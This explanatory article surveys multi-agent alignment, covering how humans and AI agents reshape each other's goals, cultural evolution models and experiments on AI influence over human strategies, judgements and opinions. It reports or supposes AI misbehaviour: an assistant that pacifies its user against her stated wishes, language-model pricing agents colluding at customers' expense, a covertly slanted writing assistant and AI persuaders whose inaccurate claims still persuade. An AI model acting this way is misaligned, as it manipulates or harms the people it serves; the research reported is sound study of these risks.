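# Multi-agent alignment: humans and AI agents whose goals change one another

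## What does it mean to align a population of humans and AI agents?

Multi-agent alignment is the problem of keeping the goals of a population of humans and AI agents acceptable when its members influence each other's goals. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Most work in the field is about one AI system and the people it serves, and takes their wishes as given. But many workplaces and online platforms now contain many AI systems that learn from people, advise them and exchange messages with one another. What people want may change during these interactions, and the AI systems may be part of the reason.

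### Agents, goals and means

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) defines an agent as anything that interacts with its environment and can usefully be described as pursuing a goal. For example, a driver who sees someone walking straight up to a crosswalk does better to assume the pedestrian wants to cross than to work out where each leg movement will lead. Companies and governments are agents in this sense, and so are many AI systems. The definition has no sharp boundary, and the same object can stop being an agent, as a walking robot does when it is sold for scrap.

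A goal here is an outcome that an agent represents and acts to bring about. This definition is slightly stricter than Korinek and Balwit's because the agent must represent the outcome in some way. It applies to both people and AI agents and implies nothing about consciousness.

Goals are easy to confuse with means. A planner who learns a quicker way to build a delivery schedule has a new means to an old goal, but one who comes to care more about cheap deliveries than punctual ones has a new goal. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological research in which people often keep the same goal and change the actions that serve it when circumstances change. A change in someone's behavior is therefore weak evidence that their goals have changed. The same caution applies to AI agents, and it matters for nearly all the evidence on this subject because experiments usually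 record actions or stated opinions.

### The standard picture

A single AI system is aligned, roughly, when it pursues what its principal (the person or body that delegates a task to it) wants. Korinek and Balwit split this into three steps: the principal has to work out its goals, convey them to the system, and rely on the system to turn them into the right actions. Any step can fail. In one of their examples, a man leaving for a party tells his phone to "call Jon", meaning his brother, and the phone calls his boss at 11 p.m.

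Developers often convey goals to a language model by training it on human feedback. People rate or compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

This method treats alignment as bringing an AI system closer to a human target. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe the ideal end point as a frictionless extension of human will, within safe limits. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods represent what people want with a single, unchanging reward function and train the system to maximise it.

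In a mixed population two assumptions of this picture fail.

A firm can test forty AI assistants separately, find that each follows its instructions, and still know nothing about what happens when they start to read each other's output. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether alignment can last in an evolving population of AI agents, rather than whether a single AI can be aligned. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) goes further and models humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth. It defines alignment by behaviour. An aligned AI instance uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses all of them to replicate itself. In such a model, the aligned share of the population can fall simply because people and firms copy some systems more than others, even if no individual system changes.

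The other assumption is that the target does not react. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Suppose its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, she goes on eating badly, and in the end she is truly satisfied. The assistant is aligned with what Alice wants at the end, but Alice at the beginning might have found the outcome horrifying. This thought experiment is not evidence of how often such things happen, but it does show that whether the assistant does what Alice wants depends on whether we judge it by her earlier or later preferences.

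Human goals would change even without AI. Kanwal and Tran collect evidence that they change with age, with hunger, between generations and as a result of people's own choices. Developers can deal with much of this by asking people about their goals more often. Goals that change in response to the AI system are a harder problem, because each new answer already reflects some of the system's influence.

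### Four channels of influence

Humans can influence the goals of other humans and of AIs, and AIs can influence the goals of humans and of other AIs. All four kinds of influence could occur in a hypothetical furniture company with twelve planners, who decide which lorry takes which order on which day. Each planner has an AI assistant that drafts schedules, gives advice and leaves notes in a shared folder that the other assistants read.

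Maria is new and sits next to a planner who would rather pay for an extra lorry than call a customer with bad news. After a month, she feels the same way. This is social learning, which means acquiring behaviour, beliefs or goals from others instead of through one's own trial and error. Korinek and Balwit remark that much of human culture, including religion and morals, serves to instil goals in people this way. Cultural evolution occurs when a whole population learns like this over a long time, and some variants of what people learn persist while others die out. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes goals in this process as filters on what a person takes up next.

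Maria's assistant, meanwhile, learns from Maria by recording which drafts she accepts. She accepts the punctual ones, so it begins to put punctual schedules at the top. Training from human feedback works the same way on a much larger scale. People also shape AI systems by choosing between them. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) count users' preference for one language model over another as a form of selection. If the company replaces one supplier's assistant with another's, that is human influence too, even though neither assistant has learned anything.

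The assistant's advice may also influence Maria. The assistant opens its morning summary with the cost of transport, which is easy to calculate, and mentions late deliveries further down. After six months, Maria regards an expensive delivery as a failure even when it arrives on the promised day. Her schedules don't show whether she has only learned that lorries cost more than she thought, which would be a change in belief, or now cares less about keeping the promise.

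The last channel is the shared folder. The export desk has thin margins, and its assistant writes in the folder that holding orders back until they fill a lorry "worked well". Other assistants read the note and start to rank full lorries first. Maria's assistant is one of them, and it now recommends such drafts to her, though she has never accepted one. The export desk's priority has reached Maria without anyone there speaking to her.

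This is why it is risky to study the channels one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues have built a mathematical model that contains three of them. Every simulated person has a set of values V and a personal assistant, and the assistant holds a picture M of those values. At each step the assistant updates its picture by the rule

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t),

so that with λ = 0.1 it closes a tenth of the distance to what its user currently values. The user, in turn, moves towards the assistant's picture by an amount α(M − V), and also towards the average of her neighbours. (Chance and feedback from the surroundings move her as well.) No assistant in the basic model learns from another assistant, so one can affect another only by way of the people in between. The shared folder would be a short cut that these equations leave out.

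Co-evolution of goals is the general name for human goals and AI agents' goals changing in response to each other. In *AGI imagined*, Zilberman (2026) distinguishes co-evolution, which he takes to be reciprocal and cyclic influence, from co-existence, in which humans and AI merely operate side by side. He adds a third term, co-formation, for a process in which only human society shapes the AI at first, but over time the two come to jointly shape the conditions under which the AI develops.

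### A research agenda for mixed societies

Han and colleagues have drawn up the broadest research programme on such populations. Their complaint is that behavioural research has mostly studied humans dealing with other humans, and they propose six directions:

- how cooperation, fairness and trust evolve in populations of humans and AI systems;
- how AI systems generate, transmit and select culture;
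- how language and behaviour change together when language models help to frame decisions;
- what people delegate to AI systems, and what the delegation does to their conduct;
- how selection acts on the different ways in which humans and AI systems arrive at a judgement, and not just on the judgement itself;
- how AI development and its regulation shape each other.

They cite experiments in support. In one, a few bots that behaved partly at random improved coordination among people on a network. In another, people bargained more fairly when they acted through an agent they had programmed. These findings are about behavior, however. The people in the network experiment may have kept the same goals and only become better at achieving them.

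The agenda itself tests nothing, and it acknowledges the limits of its existing tools. Most models treat AI agents as independent of one another, but real agents may belong to the same company and act together. There is also no settled way to connect short behavioural experiments with changes that take years in a population. This gap is a particular problem for studying goals, which probably change more slowly than tactics.

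### Aligned with the operator or with everyone affected

When many people are involved, aligning AI with "what people want" requires specifying whose wants count. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, from social alignment, where its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society and include the welfare of everyone the system affects. The two differ in how they treat externalities, which are effects on other people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated for them.

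Two examples from Korinek and Balwit show how failures of direct and social alignment differ. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and removes race from the training data to avoid racial bias, but the program reproduces the bias by using names, addresses and schools. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the program doesn't do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, discovers that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system does what Mark wanted but harms society. In a second version of Mark's story, the software and the damage are the same, but he is dismayed by the polarisation. Korinek and Balwit class this version as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark had given the system too narrow a goal.

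A system can be socially aligned and still harm someone. A company whose AI system takes customers from a rival harms that rival, but most societies permit this kind of competition. Defining society's goals is harder. Korinek and Balwit draw on the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that no general method can combine many people's preferences into one consistent ranking of all options. They therefore use a partial ranking, made up of the choices on which people broadly agree, such as saving lives. A system violates social alignment when it goes against this ranking, but the standard does not apply where people substantially disagree. The ranking also covers fewer choices as the group grows, because the furniture company's planners might agree on most things while all of humanity might agree on rather few.

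Both standards require preferences that exist before the system is judged by them. Korinek and Balwit warn that an altruist who runs an AI system on society's behalf becomes a dictator if society's preferences change and the system does not follow. Another danger, suggested by Mark's recommender, is that a system that polarises its users changes some of the preferences by which social alignment would judge it.

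### Alignment as a social process

*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025), a position paper from Mila and McGill University in Montreal, argues that the literature too often treats alignment as a "one-shot or one-directional process", in which a system aligns to some humans and then stays aligned. In groups, the paper argues, agents keep learning from one another and adapting, and these interactions partly shape their values. It describes alignment as "a dynamic and social process" that has to be maintained and is never complete.

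Carichon and colleagues separate three things that an AI agent in a group has to match: the task it shares with other agents, general human values, and the preferences of its own user. In their example, AI agents for an aid organisation, two governments and a commercial logistics firm must together deliver medical supplies after an earthquake. All of them want the aid to arrive, but the aid organisation wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the logistics firm wants to keep costs down. The agents could agree on a plan that delivers aid efficiently but distributes it unjustly. Carichon and colleagues propose the term "holistic alignment" for agents coordinating on the task without sacrificing the plurality of users' values or human well-being, and they concede that an optimal solution may not always exist.

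Carichon and colleagues infer the risks mostly from research on human groups, whose members defer to whoever sounds confident, conform to a dominant view, and spread responsibility until nobody holds it. AI agents trained to collaborate might do the same. For collusion, they cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which pricing agents that ran on language models kept prices above the competitive level, at the customers' expense. But the experiment provides little evidence about changing goals, because higher prices serve a seller's profit, and an agent can collude while still pursuing the goal its operator gave it.

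The paper contains no experiments of its own. An appendix cautions that mechanisms from human behavioural science may not carry over to AI agents and should be treated as hypotheses to test. The paper also leaves open whether the harm would come mainly from AI agents' interactions with each other or with users. It calls for test environments built to detect misalignment in groups, because existing ones mainly measure things like cooperation and task success. The case for treating alignment as a social process is therefore plausible but, on this paper's evidence, untested.

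### Why cooperation is not enough

Aligning a population of humans and AI agents involves more than cooperation, because their goals can change one another. Game theory has a great deal to offer on cooperation, but the usual problem there is to get agents with given goals to work together, or at least not to ruin each other. Even "co-evolution" can refer to changes in strategy alone. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) uses the word for settings where other evolving agents generate part of an agent's environment. One example is a game in which an attacking and a defending team adapt to each other's strategies, while the attacker's goal of breaking the defence stays the same.

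A population can cooperate perfectly on goals that people did not want at the start. Suppose we could score each planner and assistant at the furniture company from 0 to 100 on how much weight they give to punctuality relative to cost. In January the planners average 80 and the assistants 50. By December both average 45. The goal gap, the distance between the average human goal and the average AI goal at a given time, has fallen from 30 to zero. Human goal drift, the distance human goals have moved from a stated baseline, is 35 when measured from January. Planners and assistants no longer quarrel over schedules, and an auditor who compared them only in December would find nothing wrong. The auditor would need the January figures to see that the planners had moved further than the assistants.

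Agreement can also be bad for the people who agree. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, strong social influence can draw a population of different groups towards one consensus that suits most or even all of them poorly. The model makes the simplifying assumptions that values change by linear rules and that everybody has an assistant, so this outcome is a possibility to watch for rather than a forecast.

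Drift is not bad in itself. The planners may have learned that customers would happily wait two days for a cheaper sofa. Schools and public health campaigns try to change what people want, and most people accept much of that. The definition of multi-agent alignment therefore depends on which changes count as "acceptable", a question about values that measuring gap or drift cannot settle. Tomašev and colleagues face the same difficulty. Their model assumes that society's norms are moving in the right direction, and they acknowledge that it cannot distinguish a useful adaptation from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights. An assistant that held people to their old values might offer some protection against harmful changes.

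## How do goals, and not only skills, evolve in a culture?

Most theories of cultural evolution explain how people learn to reach their goals, and few explain how culture influences which goals they pursue. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Goals* (*Topics in Cognitive Science*, 2026) criticises the theories for this gap.

Part of the reason is how researchers build their models. Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, describe two kinds. In the first, a population improves something according to a fixed measure of success, as when hunters refine an arrowhead. The hunters' desire for game is an input to the model, so it cannot change. The second kind tracks how techniques and ideas accumulate and combine, but leaves out the needs they serve.

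The field's interests have played a part too. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, observe that scholars have emphasised social learning although many mechanisms drive culture at once. *Cognitive agency in socio-cultural evolution* adds that the usual models leave out how people understand and rework what they receive. Choosing a goal is presumably one way they do this. But nothing in the general theory excludes goals. The template in *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) covers how new variants arise, how people pass them on, why some do better than others and what retains them. These questions apply to goals as well as to artefacts such as arrowheads.

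### How a goal spreads

People rarely copy at random. A transmission bias is a tendency to copy some people, or some kinds of content, more than others. Suppose that nine of the twelve planners at the furniture company care most about punctuality. A newcomer who copied one colleague at random would have a 75 per cent chance of adopting that goal. A newcomer with a majority bias has a higher chance, so the common goal becomes even more common. Prestige bias can instead spread a minority goal. If everyone admires the one planner who cares mainly about cost, newcomers may copy her.

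Prestige is especially likely to pass on goals because skill is hard to copy. A newcomer cannot copy an expert's twenty years of experience, but can start wanting to be as good as the expert. Enquist, Jansson and colleagues (2024) note in *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* that expertise can become a goal for the person who observes it.

In teaching, the person who has the skill or goal takes the initiative in passing it on. If a trainer starts the first morning with a story about a sofa that arrived a day too late for a wedding, she is teaching people what to care about as well as how to fill in a schedule.

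Institutions work through rewards. If the company ties the annual bonus to transport costs, planners at first cut costs only to get the bonus. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli (2025) offers a theory of how such a change could also alter people's values. A change in social structure sets off conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly comes with a reward acquires a value of its own. Imitation slows this shift by preserving some of the old values. On this theory, planners who have earned three bonuses might come to like a full lorry for its own sake, while newcomers who copy experienced colleagues continue to value punctuality.

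The reward can be social approval instead of money. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have reinforced and punished behaviour since early in human history, and that evolutionary theorists have mostly overlooked this. But the paper defines a norm as a regularity in behaviour, so its argument applies to what people want only by extension.

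Institutions also tend to reward a stand-in, or proxy, for their goals. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* treats a competitive system as an attempt to turn a shared, abstract goal into a mechanism of selection. For example, a university that wants good research may hire by the number of publications, and habits that raise the number then spread whether or not the research is good. In the theory, selection does not depend on the purpose behind the proxy, which has an effect only through individuals who still care about it.

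Whether a goal lasts also depends on what its holders do to other people. Enquist and colleagues built a mathematical model in which people start life without any cultural traits (skills, opinions, goals and so on), meet in random pairs, and gain or lose traits in those meetings. A sender trait, such as persuasiveness, makes its holder better at passing things on. If x is the share of people who have the trait, x changes at the rate

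p_S x(1 − x) − p_0 x(1 − x) − βx.

Here p_S is the rate at which people with the trait win over people without it, p_0 is the rate at which people without the trait persuade others to drop it, and β is the rate at which people die and are replaced by newborns. The trait persists only if p_S is greater than p_0 + β, and it then settles at a share of 1 − β/(p_S − p_0) of the population. If β = 0.02 and p_S − p_0 = 0.05, that share is 60 per cent.

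Goals form a separate class in this scheme because they direct a person's own efforts and may not affect transmission. When p_S equals p_0, the first two terms cancel and only the deaths remain. A goal that doesn't affect how its holders deal with others therefore dies out when alone, but it can survive alongside traits that do help transmission. A private wish for a tidy desk would need such traits, whereas a wish to win converts to a cause itself promotes transmission.

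Enquist and colleagues conclude that sender traits are probably a stronger force in cultural evolution than receiver biases, which most research has focused on. They deliberately leave genes and inborn preferences out of their model, so it shows only what cultural transmission could do alone. It can't be used to estimate how much of what people actually want comes from cultural transmission.

A goal can spread well and still be bad for the people who hold it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares cultural evolution with natural selection, which favours reproductive success rather than animal welfare. Historically, two pressures have limited the damage, though imperfectly. A cultural variant usually needs some appeal to individuals, even if it only exploits a bias, and a variant that badly weakens its community tends to disappear when other communities outcompete it. Unlike genes, culture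 can also be deliberately steered through schools, public criticism and content moderation.

### Cultural autotelic agents

Copying, teaching and reward can explain how a goal passes from one person to another, but they explain less well where new goals come from or why someone picks one goal out of many. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Goals* tries to explain both with the notion of a cultural autotelic agent.

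An autotelic agent generates and chooses its own goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes people as doing this with a set of partly independent evaluators, including feelings, beliefs, learned associations and social norms. Each evaluator assesses a different aspect of the situation, and no single utility value summarizes their assessments. The person then chooses as a goal an imagined outcome that scores high and seems reachable.

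A person's cultural surroundings shape which goals they think of, what they expect pursuing those goals to be like, and which ones they choose. Pursuing the chosen goal then changes those surroundings. Suppose a girl grows up near a skate park. She can think of landing a kickflip as a goal because she has seen one and knows its name. Her friends took a whole summer to learn it, so she has some idea of what trying would be like, and she chooses it over the piano partly because those friends will notice. If she later invents a harder trick and younger skaters start to practise it, the next child at the park can adopt that trick as a goal too.

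The article gives intrinsic motivation, the drive to do something for its own sake, a large role in this loop. According to the article, it sustains pursuits that serve no further purpose, draws exploration towards more complex goals and maintains differences between individuals. Maintaining these differences matters because majority and prestige biases alone would tend to make people want the same things. Intrinsic motivation could thus help keep cultural evolution open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing new things and growing more complex.

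This is a theoretical framework with limited data behind it. It grew out of a project at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The project's report, *Emergent communication through curiosity-driven multi-agent reinforcement learning*, mentions a study of BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers in which recent performance and recent progress influenced which goals people chose for themselves. Direct evidence about goals is rare, but this study concerns how individuals choose goals, not how goals spread between people. The report also describes work from 2023 in which differences in people's preferences reversed the classical predictions about how opportunities for social learning affect cultural diversity.

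### A model in which means and goals evolve together

Winters and Charbonneau study a similar loop at the level of a whole society. Their computer model, bitw0r1d, consists of two strings of zeros and ones that change over time, and it has no individuals. String C represents the cultural system, which is all the society's techniques, artefacts, norms and knowledge. String S represents the search space, which is the needs, problems and goals the society faces. Longer strings represent greater complexity.

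The model measures how well the culture serves the search space by counting the smallest number of edits (inserting, deleting or changing one digit) that would turn C into S. Effectiveness is

E = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer string).

If C is 1011 and S is 1010, one edit is enough and E is 0.75. Effectiveness then determines the society's resources:

R = (length of S) × E − (length of C) × (1 − E).

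In the example, R is 3 − 1 = 2. Two strings of 100 digits with the same fit would give 75 − 25 = 50. A society can therefore become richer by serving its goals better or by taking on more complex ones, but a complex culture that fits badly takes a lot to maintain.

Each unit of resources allows one attempted change. A coin toss determines whether the change applies to the culture (C) or the search space (S), and the change deletes, flips or inserts a digit at random, with equal probability. Winters and Charbonneau vary two parameters, η and λ, that affect whether the society adopts the change. The society always adopts a change that improves effectiveness. It adopts any other change with probability 1 − η if the change affects the culture and 1 − λ if it affects the search space. With η at 0.8, the society adopts, on average, one in five useless or harmful changes to the culture.

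The parameter λ distinguishes this model from its predecessors. When λ is high, the society mostly adopts new goals that suit what it can already do. Winters and Charbonneau give the example of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the 1960s, a goal people set when rocketry, knowledge of orbital mechanics and the necessary supply chains were available. Goals can also lead to new means, as when people who wanted higher farm yields developed synthetic fertilisers. Solutions also create new problems, so a society that depends on fire for warmth has to find fuel and get rid of smoke.

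Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of η and λ. Every society began with strings of two digits and a reserve of 100 resources. A run stopped after 10,000 steps, when the culture reached 10,000 digits, or when the resources ran out. About 98 per cent of runs ended because the resources ran out.

| η (culture) | λ (search space) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | Every run collapsed |
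| 0.01 | 0.99 | No run lasted 10,000 steps |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Some runs lasted, with the culture chasing goals that moved at random |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Longest average survival (about 3,060 steps), but many runs stayed very simple |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Largest share of runs to reach 10,000 steps (about 11.4 per cent) |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Open-ended growth came early, was more common and accelerated |

Growth became open-ended where chance was present but weaker than selection. Without enough chance, a society settled into a few simple goals that it served very well, and stayed there. With too much chance, culture and goals stopped matching and the society went bankrupt. At levels in between, random changes kept disrupting the match between culture and goals, and selection kept repairing it. Since there are more ways to lengthen a string than to shorten or alter it, many of the repairs were additions.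 These raised the society's resources, which allowed more attempts and sped up growth.

The 98 per cent figure is a share of runs over a grid of settings, so it doesn't estimate how often real societies fail. Some results also depend on the formula for resources. Winters and Charbonneau attribute the difference between the second and third rows of the table largely to this formula, because it penalizes misfit more as the culture grows. They also assume that each added digit in S is worth the same, that societies split their efforts evenly between C and S, and that societies never trade or fight with one another.

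The model's main weakness for studying goals is that S combines them with needs and problems. The model makes it plausible that a society's aims and abilities shape each other, but it does not represent any person whose goals change. It also provides no basis for judging whether aims should adapt to abilities or the reverse. A society that drops every goal it cannot meet has the same perfect effectiveness as one that learns to meet them all.

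### Artificial agents that set their own goals

Some AI researchers came to these questions because they wanted agents that would keep learning without a list of tasks. They worked mainly with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. A 2020 survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, objected that such research rarely considered social interaction and, when it did, treated it as direct teaching that left the agent no autonomy. It suggested that agents might learn goals that are meaningful to people if they lived in richer social worlds and interacted with humans.

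Two years later, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) developed this into a full proposal in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*. They found that existing algorithms still produced too narrow a range of goals and generalised poorly, and called for immersing autotelic agents in human culture. The idea goes back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who traced much of a child's thinking to earlier interactions with other people. For example, a child whose father talks her through a jigsaw puzzle later talks herself through another. An artificial agent would likewise use what it learned from conversations to think for itself, including about what to try next.

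The first attempts used a language model in place of the people. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), an agent explores a text-based world while a language model describes what the agent has just achieved. The model also suggests new, more abstract goals, breaks them down into steps the agent has already mastered, and provides a reward function for each goal to measure whether the agent has succeeded. The agents learned many skills although nobody had written goals or rewards by hand.

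*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* presents the language model as an imperfect substitute for human cultural transmission, meant to capture some of people's common sense and interests. Transmission ran only from the model to the agent, since no person was there to learn anything from the agent. The model also proposed the goals and supplied the test for whether the agent had reached them, so an error in the model could have affected both.

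In 2023, as part of the project at Inria, Nisioti and colleagues studied curious agents that choose their own goals. Agents that choose independently build up varied skills but fail at tasks that need two of them, because they seldom pursue the same goal at the same time. (Two agents that each pick at random from six goals will match one time in six on average.) In the researchers' Goal-coordination game, each agent maximised only its own reward, yet the agents developed a shared code of signals and used it to align their goals. They did as well as agents with centralised training. Inria describes the method as workable for small groups, but large populations and richer sets of goals as an open problem. The agents were agreeing on which known goal to pursue next, which is a smaller change than coming to care about something new.

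Since 2025, the work has branched out from these earlier systems. Oudeyer, who heads the Flowers team at Inria in Bordeaux, lists MAGELLAN (2025) among his recent key papers. In it, autotelic agents built on language models navigate large sets of goals by predicting their own learning progress. His team has also had language models set themselves programming puzzles and improve by solving them. Inria's report adds studies from 2025 in which models that handle both images and text generate goals for exploring simulated worlds, and others in which language models pass texts down a chain. The framework of cultural autotelic agents brings these ideas back to humans. In some of the newer tools, people guide the machine's exploration, but the results Inria reports from these tools are about what the machine discovers. Experiments on humans are needed to find out whether the people who guide it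 come away with different goals.

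## What evidence is there that AI systems change what people want?

AI systems can change how people solve problems, how they judge what they see and which policies they support. It is much less clear whether they also change people's goals, because the best experiments didn't measure goals. A change in how someone solves problems is the weakest evidence that her goals have changed. A change in her opinions is stronger evidence, but still ambiguous. She may come to support a lower speed limit because she now cares more about safety, or because she has learned how many lives it would save.

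### Strategies

The clearest evidence that people can learn something from a machine and pass it on comes from an experiment led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. For *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people online to play a game. A player makes ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each move has a visible reward or loss. The obvious strategy is to take 200 on every move, for a total of 2,000. The best strategy starts with three losses of 50 to reach a part of the network where the other seven moves earn 400 each, for a total of 2,650.

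People tend to avoid the early losses, so they never find out what comes after them. A program that learned by trial and error discovered the better strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks, while people completed six in the same time.

The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations were entirely human. In the other half, three copies of the program replaced three people in the first generation only. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them, and then tried the same network alone. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. The networks kept changing, so memorising a route didn't help.

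In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others then learned it. People learned it in every generation in 9 of the 15 mixed populations, but it died out in the other six. The mixed populations' advantage fell from about 405 points in the generation that could copy the machines directly to about 229 points in the last. People did more than imitate moves, since about 30 to 50 per cent of players in the mixed populations described the strategy in their own words in each generation after the first.

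*La IA puede cambiar la evolución cultural humana* (Piacente, 2026), a press account of the experiment, reports the main figures correctly and asks how deeply AI might change human culture. The experiment provides little evidence about whether AI changes people's goals. Players wanted points throughout, because their bonus depended on them, and they learned a better way to get them.

The result may not carry over to goals either, because players could see which strategy scored higher. About 87 per cent of those who chose someone to learn from picked the player with the best score on offer. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery can change a culture if people would rarely make it themselves, can learn it, and can recognise its advantage. In their simulations, the better strategy did not last when it was hard to pass on or when agents could not tell who was doing well. Goals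 have no such score, so while Maria's assistant at the furniture company could prove to her that full lorries are cheaper, it could not prove in the same way that she ought to care more about cost than punctuality. If AI systems spread goals, they probably do so in other ways, such as through prestige, repetition or reward.

Four years earlier, members of the same group had found that a machine's influence quickly faded. In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022), 177 people played a similar game in chains of eight, each seeing only the previous player's solution. An algorithm took the second place in half of the 1,600 chains. The researchers chose half of the networks so that people's dislike of large losses would lower their scores. On these networks, the person after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than comparable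 players in all-human chains. The next person gained about 13 points, which could have been chance, and later players gained nothing. People also copied about a sixth fewer moves from the algorithm than from humans with equally good scores, although nobody told them which solutions came from the algorithm.

Several differences could explain why the machine's influence lasted in the 2026 experiment but not in the 2022 one. The researchers had tuned the 2022 algorithm to play about as well as a person, whereas the 2026 program had a strategy worth up to 650 points more. The 2022 chains had only one player per generation, so one person who disliked the algorithm's moves could end its influence. In 2026 there were eight players per generation, and most of them sought out the best score. Losses were also less frightening in 2026, at 50 points against a top gain of 400, compared with 100 against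 140 in 2022. Players in 2026 practised a general rule over four networks, while those in 2022 had 15 seconds to enter each solution. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences mattered most.

In a simulation in the 2022 paper, algorithms have a lasting effect if they keep reappearing along the chain. This is closer to everyday life, where people return to their assistants repeatedly. Players of the board game Go still want to win, but their moves may show a lasting effect of this kind. Brinkmann and colleagues cite evidence that human players' moves have come to resemble an AI program's much more closely since 2017, when such a program became available to the public.

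### Judgements

An AI system can also make people's judgements worse. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one, 50 people saw groups of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition system on these 5,000 answers, and it amplified the bias, answering "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.

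New participants then did the task with this system. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the system's, and could change their mind. Before working with the system, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. While they worked with it, their first answers, given before they saw the system's, were "more sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average and 61.4 per cent in the last block of trials. The average increase was 0.84 standard deviations (d = 0.84). Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

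No such increase occurred when people saw other people's answers, partly because those answers were less biased. The label also mattered, since the same AI answers had a weaker effect on people who thought a human had given them.

These figures show what people learned while they could still see the AI's answers, so they are not evidence of a lasting change. The participants' goal does not appear to have changed either, since the question about the faces had a right answer and they were presumably still trying to give it. The experiment is relevant to the co-evolution of goals mainly because it shows that an AI system can learn a small human tendency and exaggerate it, and that other people can then learn the exaggerated version from the system. It is not yet known whether priorities can be passed on in the same way.

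### Opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) showed that a writing assistant built on GPT-3, a language model now long out of date, could influence its users without arguing with them. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and hidden instructions made it favour one side.

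People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The effects on survey answers were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), and Jakesch and colleagues measured them in the same session as the writing, which took about six minutes on average. Most users did not notice the slant, and even among those who disagreed with their assistant, only 30 per cent found its suggestions unbalanced.

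One explanation Jakesch and colleagues consider is that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour, including what they have just written. People could plausibly infer their goals this way too. A planner who approves cheap schedules every morning because the assistant lists them first might conclude that she cares about cost. The experiment did not test this.

Newer models are more persuasive, and in text they now persuade better than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, using analysis plans fixed in advance. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.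 The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in attitude compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
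| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to short messages sent at human typing speed. The limit also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across humans and AI systems, those who made more claims persuaded more people, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

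In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and talking to an AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

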